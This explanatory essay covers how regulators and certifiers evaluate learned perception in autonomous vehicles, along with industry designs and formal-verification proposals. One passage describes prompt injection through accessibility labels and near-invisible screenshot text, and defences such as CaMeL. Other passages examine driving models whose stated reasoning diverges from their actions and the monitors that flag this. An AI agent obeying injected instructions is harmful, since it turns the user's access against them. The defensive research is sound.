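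## What regulators and certifiers accept as evidence

A manufacturer can't collect a crash record until its cars are on the road, so somebody has to decide whether to allow them there without one. In Europe, Japan and China, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if they prove unsafe. Either way, whoever decides needs evidence about cars that haven't yet driven many miles. Engineers have an established way to supply such evidence for ordinary software.

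### Tracing requirements to code

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, starts from hazards, such as brakes that fail to respond. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could prevent it. The ratings determine how strict the rest of the process must be, on a scale from A to D. Engineers then set a safety goal, divide it into requirements for the system, its software and each unit of code, and test at every level.

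DO-178C, the equivalent guidance for aircraft software, is stricter about traceability. At its highest level, for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to the requirement. They must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement, because it might do something nobody asked for.

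The tests must also exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose a program brakes if the gap is too short and either the radar or the camera confirms an obstacle. At the highest level, the tests must show that each of these three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough. Such testing doesn't prove that the software is correct, but a reviewer can ask why any line of code is there.

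### Where a trained network breaks the trace

A camera network's code passes code-coverage tests far too easily. It consists mostly of loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. A single photograph runs every line, and since some neurons will be positive and others negative, it also covers both outcomes of each ReLU branch in the code. One image can therefore fully cover the code, though nobody would accept it as a test of pedestrian detection.

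The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which engineers can't trace to or from requirements. An engineer can write "detect a pedestrian 60 metres ahead" but can't divide this into requirements for pixels. Nor can anyone name the requirement that a given one of the 250,000 parameters in NVIDIA's steering network fulfils. If engineers treated parameters like unexplained code, they would have to delete the whole network. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns in a conference paper that learned behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

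ISO 26262 has a further limitation, because it deals with malfunctions such as a broken camera or a programming error. A network that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes may have calculated exactly what its parameters dictate, on hardware in perfect order. Three newer standards address this kind of failure:

- ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any fault. Developers must look for conditions that make perception fail, such as the glare in the Tesla investigation, and test them. They must also argue that the risk from conditions they haven't found is acceptably low.
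- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends safety requirements to the data, for example to which conditions the training images must include and how accurate their labels must be. It also requires an argument that the trained network is safe enough, and monitoring after release.
- UL 4600 asks for a safety case for the whole product. For learned perception, developers have to argue that their list of object types is adequate and that their training and test data suit the roads where the car will drive.

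All three require developers to choose their own targets and justify them. None sets a maximum rate at which a car may fail to detect pedestrians, and none requires a mathematical proof.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions because there are two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides how much of the global technical regulation to put into national law, and any country that can't adopt it must give reasons.

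Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July.

The rules have four main parts, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarise:

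- a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for handling risk from design to retirement
- evidence that simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
- a safety case consisting of claims, arguments and evidence
- monitoring in service, with a data recorder in each car and reports of serious events to the authorities

According to a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. The US braking standard, by contrast, specifies the speeds at which a car must avoid a collision, so anyone with a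 test track can check whether a car complies.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the draft but objected to this vagueness. The draft requires the system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" but doesn't define that level or how to demonstrate it. It also doesn't define how much validation is "sufficient", although its rules on simulation extend to the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance has an interest in requirements that are easy to meet, but its objection is fair because two authorities could reach opposite decisions from the same file. However, a fixed list of tests would encourage manufacturers to train their systems for those tests.

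The Alliance also criticised the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar promise in their safe-distance model, but had to specify reaction times, braking rates and right of way before they could prove anything. The draft acknowledges that causation is complex and leaves it to judgement whether the system caused a collision. The Alliance would prefer to require only the absence of unreasonable risk. This is a weaker requirement, but it is no easier to measure.

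### What the rules require of perception

The draft that Sidley quotes requires the system to detect and respond to what matters for driving. This applies to the behaviour of the whole system, so a car that stops for a pedestrian satisfies it whether or not any component outputs the label "pedestrian". The rules don't appear to require perception to be a separate module or its outputs to be explainable, and Sidley notes that they mandate no specific technology. The mandate for the next phase of work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also requires amendments to be technology-neutral.

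Somebody has to decide what a car must respond to, even without a required list of outputs. In May 2026 a representative of Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed deciding on the definition.

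The duty to explain collisions may still favour systems with named outputs. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes a proposal that would require a manufacturer to analyse the root cause of a collision during testing before approval and, if its system contributed, show how it had corrected the problem. Uber's logs of named outputs made such an analysis possible after the Tempe crash.

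The other duty is monitoring. The European Commission tested warning signs that could reveal danger before anyone is hurt, using US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. A manufacturer that wants to report following distance or time to collision needs measurements of distance and speed, even if its planner doesn't use them.

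In October 2026, Japan asked the drafting group to identify the issues with end-to-end systems and then discuss whether they need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, Japan recognises that these systems may respond more flexibly and need less detailed maps, but is concerned that people can't easily follow their decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so any rule about a network's internal workings is probably years away.

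Britain has suggested a way for suppliers to have a driving system approved separately from the car, so that an authority could avoid repeating the same audit for every car model that uses it. The approval would cover the entire driving system, so perception would still have no approval of its own. The British paper warns that the requirements would be hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, and that suppliers may withhold information.

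Retraining causes another difficulty because, according to a paper on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained network is a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing the manufacturer's procedures for developing AI instead, so that each update wouldn't need a new approval. Companies could then correct faults faster, but regulators would rely more on the companies' own tests. Such tests can miss a serious fault, as they did with the Waymo release that made cars drive past stopped school buses.

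### Testing behaviour in Europe

The EU has had approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, in Regulation 2022/1426. The recitals describe criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept, the traffic scenarios it covers and the results of its simulations.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that regulators adopted this approach because they can't fully inspect or verify such systems in a laboratory. He identifies three changes. Approval is limited to a stated operational design domain. Tests now assess how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios, whereas older tests examined the mechanisms of particular components. And road tests and monitoring after sale make testing a vehicle harder to distinguish from using it. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, which remains when the vehicles are on the road, and that members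 of the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

Authorities also monitor ordinary cars after sale, so the difference is partly one of degree. But an ordinary brake that passes its tests will work much the same way in another city, while a perception network may not. For example, the TFv6 driving system scored low in an unfamiliar simulated town.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, a March 2026 amendment, allows unlimited production of cars that park themselves without a driver. Other driverless cars remain limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The parking system may not exceed 30 km/h. At that speed, a car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 11 metres, so perception has to work only at short range. The system may also use sensors installed in the car park, so engineers could use simple hand-designed sensing much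 like a factory scanner's.

In one test, the car must detect and stop before the "smallest relevant object". The tester places this object on the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The rule defines the object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. A manufacturer could therefore try to choose a standing child rather than a crawling one. The definition doesn't rule this out, but the authority can refuse the choice because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional conditions.

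Passing in eight locations would also be very weak statistical evidence. Even if the locations were independent random samples of the conditions the car will meet, eight passes would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than 31% of the time. The test can expose a bad system, but an authority has to rely on the manufacturer's other evidence to estimate how often a good one fails.

### China's mandatory standard

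In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a mandatory standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it covers cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves under set conditions, whether they need a person ready to take over (Level 3) or not (Level 4). It excludes automated parking. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and test in simulation, on test sites and on roads. Level 3 vehicles must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

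China's approach is close to that of the UN rules. In January 2026 China's representative told the drafting group that the national rule was based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). More detail could make testers' decisions more consistent. The ministry's announcement, as China Daily reports it, describes tests and driving ability but no separate requirement for perception.

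### Tesla's application in the Netherlands

Tesla's application to bring FSD (Supervised) to Europe through the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, shows how an end-to-end system can fit into existing rules. In November 2025 the RDW said Tesla was due to demonstrate in February 2026 that the system met the requirements.

The application combined two legal routes. One is UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and brake while a driver remains responsible. Its introduction, on EUR-Lex, states that such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions" because the driver is expected to be in control at all times. The regulation uses "shall" for what a system must always do and "shall aim to" for what may not always be possible. An authority can therefore approve a system knowing that it will sometimes miss things.

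The other route is Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which covers new technology that existing rules don't allow. The manufacturer must explain why the technology doesn't fit the rules, describe its effects on safety, and supply test results showing that it is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can grant provisional approval for its own country while the European Commission decides, and other countries may accept that approval. Neither route requires named intermediate outputs from the network or proof of any of its properties.

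Tesla said in 2025 that its staff had driven more than a million kilometres with the system in 17 European countries. Even if nobody was injured on those drives, they would show with 95% confidence only that the injury rate was below 4.8 per million miles. That limit is higher than the human rate of 3.9 in Waymo's comparison, and a driver was supervising throughout. The drives may have been useful for finding faults, but the safety argument has to rest mainly on other tests and on the driver. Tesla would need a new argument if it wanted approval for the system to drive without a driver supervising.

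### Aviation's attempt to restore the trace

Aviation regulators are trying to extend the older model of certification to machine learning. Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, a developer still begins with requirements for the function, but then derives requirements for the data, collects and labels the data, and records how it trained the network. The developer tests the network on separate data, then again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. A reviewer can ask why the developer chose each dataset and which requirement each test supports, but not why a particular parameter has its value.

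Developers first have to show that their data are correct and represent the conditions of use. For a network that guides an aircraft to a runway by camera, those conditions might include distance, approach angle, time of day, visibility and type of runway. Dividing each into ten categories gives 100,000 combinations, and developers have to justify omitting any of them from the images. The dataset can still look complete while missing a condition that nobody listed, such as a wet runway that reflects the sky.

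The declared operating domain has to match the data. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask where the limits of the domain are and what the system should not be used for. It also suggests they ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions, and how the operator will notice if conditions drift from those in the data.

Generalisation means that a network performs about as well on new data as on the data it learned from. A calculation shows why developers need separate test images to demonstrate it. If each parameter in NVIDIA's steering network takes 32 bits, training selects one of 2⁸ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. A standard bound that holds for all of them at once is

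*n* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*ε*²

where *N* is the number of possible networks, *n* the number of independent training images, *ε* the largest allowed gap between the error rate on those images and the true one, and 1 − *δ* the confidence. For a gap of one percentage point and 99% confidence, *n* is about 28 billion. If the developer instead fixes the network first and then tests it on images it has never used, *N* is 1 and the formula gives about 23,000 images, as it did for perception contracts. More refined bounds for training data exist, but test data avoid most of the problem.

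Even so, a gap of one percentage point is far too large for a function that may fail only once in a billion hours. Learning assurance therefore gives a reviewer much better evidence about how a network was developed, but doesn't by itself reduce the network's failure rate to the level expected of critical aircraft software.

EASA has moved cautiously. Its 2024 concept paper gives guidance for AI systems that assist or work with people, but EASA warns that the guidance is not yet definitive and that following it doesn't guarantee approval. The paper's worked examples include Daedalean's visual landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). In June 2026 it published a third issue of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this draft adds reinforcement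 learning, symbolic AI and operations that don't require a human user to be present.

The 2024 paper also discussed ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard that committees of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE were still writing. The standard is meant to give developers of machine learning an agreed way to satisfy a regulator, as DO-178C does for developers of conventional software. Its first version covers networks that finish learning before they enter service.

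The concept paper reports that high safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based methods, in which people write the rules. Car regulators create less pressure to do this, because they mostly judge how the finished vehicle drives. Aviation can also be more cautious, because many early uses of AI assist a pilot who can ignore the advice.

### What an approval establishes

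The braking car's safety case might rest on three claims:

- the brakes achieve 5 m/s² on wet and dry roads, according to track tests
- the controller stops the car in time if the reported distance is at most 10% too long, according to a mathematical proof
- perception reports every obstacle in time and within that error, according to labelled images, simulations and road tests

In this safety case, only the claim about the controller is supported by a proof, and replacing that proof with simulations would not make the safety case unacceptable under the UN rules. For an end-to-end network, the developer might drop the separate claims about the controller and perception and argue directly from tests of the whole car.

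Regulators and certifiers have to judge whether a safety case is convincing as a whole, because they can't simply add up the evidence for each claim. Suppose a case depends on 20 claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. The probability that all 20 are true is about 36% if the claims are independent, and zero if no two can be false at once. Real cases may contain hundreds of claims, and reviewers rarely know how the doubts about them are related.

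The people who write and check a safety case can misjudge it badly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Those who wrote and checked the case had largely set out to document what they already believed.

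To counter this, UL 4600 requires independent assessment and calls for developers to look for evidence against their own claims. The UN rules add audits, tests by the authority and reports on vehicles in service. An argument that has survived a hostile review deserves more trust than a manufacturer's assurance. But approval shows only that an authority accepted the argument for a particular version of a system. That argument may contain no proof about perception, or no proof at all, and outsiders can rarely check because manufacturers seldom publish their safety cases in full.

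## Whether advanced AI systems keep any designed perception

Regulators mostly let companies choose how a car perceives its surroundings. Companies will therefore largely decide whether future cars still have named distances and objects that we can prove things about. Several companies have described their designs, though usually on their own blogs and with few measurements.

### Waymo's two channels

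Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a network with three parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

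Waymo's driving network combines learned perception with a designed interface. Its parts exchange embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, but it also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Waymo uses these named outputs to check decisions while the car drives, to run simulations and to score driving during training.

In Waymo's cars, a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this layer "AI-based" and says it tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws. What can be proved about the layer depends on each rule and on what carries out the test.

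A path that turns with a radius of 50 metres, taken at 20 metres a second, produces a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, or 8 m/s². If ordinary code rejects every path above 4 m/s², a short proof can show that no such path reaches the steering, without any information about the surroundings. Engineers could also prove that no accepted path crosses the box around any object on the system's list. To prove that the path hits nobody, they would have to show that the list is complete and the boxes are accurate. If a learned model replaces this code, even enforcement of the acceleration limit is uncertain until someone verifies the model.

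Waymo calls the layer independent, but it wrote in an earlier post that the world decoder also produces "signals for trajectory validation". At least some of the information used to check the path therefore seems to come from the network that proposes it. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the path and the signals may both be wrong, and the check may not catch the error.

### The case for dropping the list

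Tesla and Wayve, a British driving-software company, argue for one network without fixed interfaces. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, concedes that the modular approach was much easier to debug. But he says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "codifying human values was really difficult".

One of his examples is a car that can either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. An engineer would have to assign a penalty to each option, then do the same for thousands of similar choices. Recordings of human drivers already contain those choices. Another compares chickens about to cross the road with geese staying where they are. A list that gives only class, position and speed would describe both as stationary birds, but a driver could tell from their posture which ones to wait for.

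Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, makes the same point about lost information, which is why the parts of Waymo's system exchange embeddings. Mathematically, if *o* is the sensor data and *ĉ* = *g*(*o*) is the list computed from it, any plan based on *ĉ* is also a plan based on *o*. The best possible planner with access to *o* is therefore at least as good as the best one limited to *ĉ*. An interface can improve driving only because real planners have limited data and computing power.

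Wayve adds that a single network can adapt more easily to new cities, since nobody has to rewrite its components for each one. This is plausible, but Understanding AI judges that Waymo's system also seems perfectly capable of generalising to them.

These arguments draw on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and general methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. In vision, networks that learned their own features did better than detectors people had designed for edges and other features. If driving follows this pattern, a list of objects that helps the car today will eventually limit how well it drives.

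Waymo accepts much of this. It has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, so that data can determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". But Sutton's cases are about performance, such as games won or words recognised, and nobody had to prove in advance that the error rate would be below, say, one in a billion. His argument is a good reason to expect learned perception to drive better, but not to expect that anyone will be able to prove it safe. It also applies mainly to lists that restrict what the planner receives, because a list used only for checking doesn't limit what the planner can learn.

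### How much data a named scene saves

In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), two of Mobileye's leaders, defend the use of a named description of the scene in statistical terms. They divide a learned system's error into bias, which arises when the design can't represent reality fully, and variance, which arises when the system fits limited data too closely. A named description of the scene adds bias but reduces variance. A single network avoids that source of bias but needs enormous amounts of data to reduce its variance.

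They illustrate the effort involved with a system that fails once in a million hours. Its failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each occurring once in a billion hours. To reach Mobileye's target of one failure in ten million hours, the developer has to fix 900 of these situations. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would initially have one failure a day between them, and they estimate that the work would take around three years.

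This is too optimistic, because every repair makes the next failure rarer. The expected time is

1,000 × (1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 2,300 days

or more than six years, even if every repair works and causes no new failures. With ten million cars, however, it would take less than eight months. The example therefore supports named outputs for companies with small fleets better than for those with very large ones. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also admit that nobody knows how rare failures are really distributed.

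Waymo says it has tried pure end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that they did not meet the company's "safety bar" at its scale. Neither the article nor Waymo's posts give figures for that comparison. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour its own head start.

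### Mobileye, General Motors and NVIDIA

Other companies combine learned and designed parts differently. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system in which engineers develop perception, planning and control separately. Cameras, radar and lidar provide overlapping information, and the RSS safe-distance rules stay fixed because, in Mobileye's view, a network doesn't need to learn them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz add that another subsystem could bypass the description of the scene in named elements and recover some of the information that description leaves out.

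*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a planner at General Motors that receives embeddings together with named tracks of road users and a map. Guardrails then act directly on the planned path, using physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal argues that guardrails alone would leave an end-to-end network hard to inspect, so the design also keeps the named outputs. But the planner and the named outputs depend on the same encoders, so the same error can affect both, as at Waymo.

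NVIDIA runs two complete driving systems, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described at the CES trade show in January 2026. One is learned, and the other is a conventional system whose steps engineers can trace. An evaluator determines whether the learned system can handle the current situation, and the conventional one takes over if it can't. The car therefore has a fallback with a designed interface, but the evaluator has to recognise difficult situations, which is itself a perception problem.

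| Company | What the planner receives | What checks or replaces the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | embeddings, objects and their attributes | a separate "AI-based" layer |
| General Motors | embeddings, named tracks and a map | guardrails on the path |
| Mobileye | mainly a named scene | RSS rules |
| NVIDIA | a vision-language model's internal numbers | a conventional driving system |
| Wayve | one network's internal numbers | a "safety expert sub-system" |

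Wayve has published little about its safety subsystem. According to Understanding AI, Wayve and Tesla may play down how modular their systems are, partly because investors like the idea of a single network. Tesla's cars also show the driver a display of the scene with objects identified by type. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that Tesla trains its system to produce this output because doing so reduces the data needed to learn driving. The experiments with UniAD are evidence for this effect.

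### Learned replacements for tokenisers and image encoders

General AI models are losing some of their designed inputs too. A language model normally receives text through a tokeniser, a separate program that splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model therefore doesn't receive individual letters, which is one reason language models long struggled to count the letters in a word.

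In late 2024 Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta presented the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads the raw bytes of text. A small network estimates how hard each byte is to predict, and the model starts a new group of bytes where the text becomes harder to predict. At eight billion parameters, it matched a comparable model with a tokeniser and could run with as little as half the computation. In 2025 Sukjun Hwang and colleagues went further with H-Net, which learns where to divide the text as part of its main training. It outperformed a tokeniser-based model trained with the same data and computing power.

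Image processing has developed similarly. Many vision-language models use a separately trained encoder to convert an image before the language model processes it. In 2025, Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to compare this design with a single network that handles image patches and text from the start. They found no inherent advantage in the separate encoder, and the single network did better at smaller model sizes.

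These results support Sutton, but they involve little loss in what can be proved. A tokeniser's pieces are fragments of words with no defined connection to the physical world, and an image encoder's features are already emergent. Replacing the tokeniser or the encoder removes a design choice without removing a quantity like *d* from a safety argument.

### Agents that read a page or a screen

Software agents that operate a computer can perceive it through structured data or through screenshots. A web page's accessibility tree, for example, is structured data that lists each button and text field with its role and label. A screenshot shows the agent what a person would see.

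Structured data worked better than screenshots at first. When Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced the OSWorld benchmark in 2024, the best agent with the accessibility tree completed about 12% of its tasks, and the best with screenshots alone completed less than 6%. People completed 72%. By September 2025, Anthropic had reported 61% on a revised version of the benchmark for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which works from screenshots. Screenshots also work for programs that provide no usable tree.

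Accessibility trees and screenshots are both open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. An accessibility tree has a defined structure, but its labels are free text and can contain commands. In 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave showed that an AI browser could follow instructions in a screenshot even when the text was too faint for people to notice.

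Restricting what the model that reads untrusted input can pass to the rest of the system gives better protection than choosing one kind of input. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, in which one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted page only to fill in values the program needs. An interpreter records where each value came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a private file to an address that came from a web page. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

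If the program reads a meeting date from the page, the field accepts only a date, so it can't hold an instruction to forward the user's inbox. Engineers can prove that, whatever the page contains, the agent will take only actions that the program and its rules allow. They can't prove that the date is correct, because the attacker may have written a false one. Likewise, they can't prove that the values passed through a designed interface in a car are correct.

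*Containment Verification* (2026) extends this approach to the layer between an agent and the outside world. The proof assumes the AI might return any possible action and shows that the layer enforces its rules in every case. For example, the layer might refuse to delete any file outside one folder. The proof holds for an AI of any ability because the layer can read the file's location exactly, whereas a monitor in a car has no direct access to the scene.

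### Written reasoning as an interface

Some driving models write a reason before they produce a path, which could provide a new kind of readable interface. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an NVIDIA model that links each decision to a cause, as in "slow down because the traffic light is red". NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. The written reason could support a safety argument only if it were true and the path followed it.

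Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked both conditions for 150 outputs of the later Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, in most cases because the text mentioned something that the images didn't support. One explanation referred to a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that didn't match the explanation, so only 74 of the 150 outputs met both conditions. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases but in only 16 of 42 lane-change cases. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

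Mismatches were still useful as warnings. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that followed the text. A monitor that flagged every mismatch would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms. The automatic monitors that Yu and colleagues built had to recognise the mismatches themselves, and they also made mistakes.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the explanations of four models influence the planned path. The researchers edited the explanations and left the images unchanged. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the stated decision moved the path by at most 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. The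 paths of AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was missing or meaningless than when it stated a different decision.

They also compared the direction in each unedited explanation with the side on which the path ended:

| Model | Test data | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 |
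| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but this result probably overstates the problem. If a model writes "nudge left" on a road that bends gently to the right, the car may move half a metre left within its lane and still end up several metres to the right of where it was heading. Yu and colleagues found that monitors judged such cases better when they received positions relative to the lane. But this measurement problem can't explain the weak effect of the edited text.

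Other findings conflict. *VLADriveBench* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shaped its actions, while ORION's did not. The simulator's images differed from Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely less on its cameras, so the paper treats the measured effects as upper limits. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) also found a disconnect between reasoning and action in GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. GPT-4o correctly described a car as driving straight but planned a path that followed false information in its prompt.

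Alpamayo's construction makes such gaps possible. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part that generates the path reads all the vision-language model's stored internal numbers, including those for the images. The images can therefore affect the path directly, not only through the sentence. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define faithful reasoning to rule this out. If someone changes the sentence from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the images' original influence must not reach the path by any other route.

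A designer could force the path to follow the system's stated reasoning by giving the path generator only that reasoning. But a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't include her distance, and one long enough to include everything relevant would take too long to write. Training alone doesn't guarantee that the path follows the reasoning either. When Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, the paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

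Written reasoning could also fail as a warning signal when images are badly corrupted. *Lost in Fog* (2026) compared explanations for clean and corrupted images and treated any change in the text as an alarm. At least 79% of alarms coincided with a shift of more than five metres in the path. Under the heaviest noise, the alarm missed more than a third of such shifts because the model kept producing fluent explanations while its path went wrong. A car on the road has no clean copy of the image for comparison, so a practical alarm would have less information.

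### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious programme, which would make a named description of the world compulsory. It would place three components around an AI system. A world model describes mathematically what the system's actions would cause. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

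For the braking car, the world model would contain the equations of motion and the specification would be *d* > 0. The AI itself could remain a black box, because the verifier could check each output before the car acted on it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still.

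The verifier also needs a description of the car's current situation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics can't supply these starting conditions and that the system has to infer them from observations. Their framework therefore needs perception with named outputs, even if the AI that proposes the actions doesn't use them.

They also give a formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. A car that makes 20 decisions a second takes 72,000 steps an hour. With *ε* at one in a million, the guaranteed probability that the proof holds for an hour is only 93%. To guarantee less than one failure in a billion hours, *ε* would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

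Andrew Dickson objects that the proposal's proofs apply to simplified models and not to the world, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions fully enough. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

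Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for a safety proof, and it doesn't need complete starting conditions. If observations depart from the model, a monitor can switch to a cautious backup. The commenter Agustin_Martinez_Suñe adds that the framework allows for probabilities of harm and doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

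Ammann's reply works well for quantities with a known error limit, which a proof can cover with a safety margin. But if a camera network might miss any object, a model that allows for every possibility must always include an undetected person just ahead, so the car could never move. To avoid this, someone has to assume a limit on what perception misses, and proving that limit is the problem the framework was supposed to help with.

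*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of designing perception by hand with the example of a physicist who could write a program that steers a rocket, but not the exact image-processing method she uses to recognise her mother. It says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". Learned world models are improving quickly, but *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that they usually don't represent their operating assumptions and safety limits explicitly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety.

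Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped a planned effort to train specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from that effort to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on requiring such safeguards is less likely than before.

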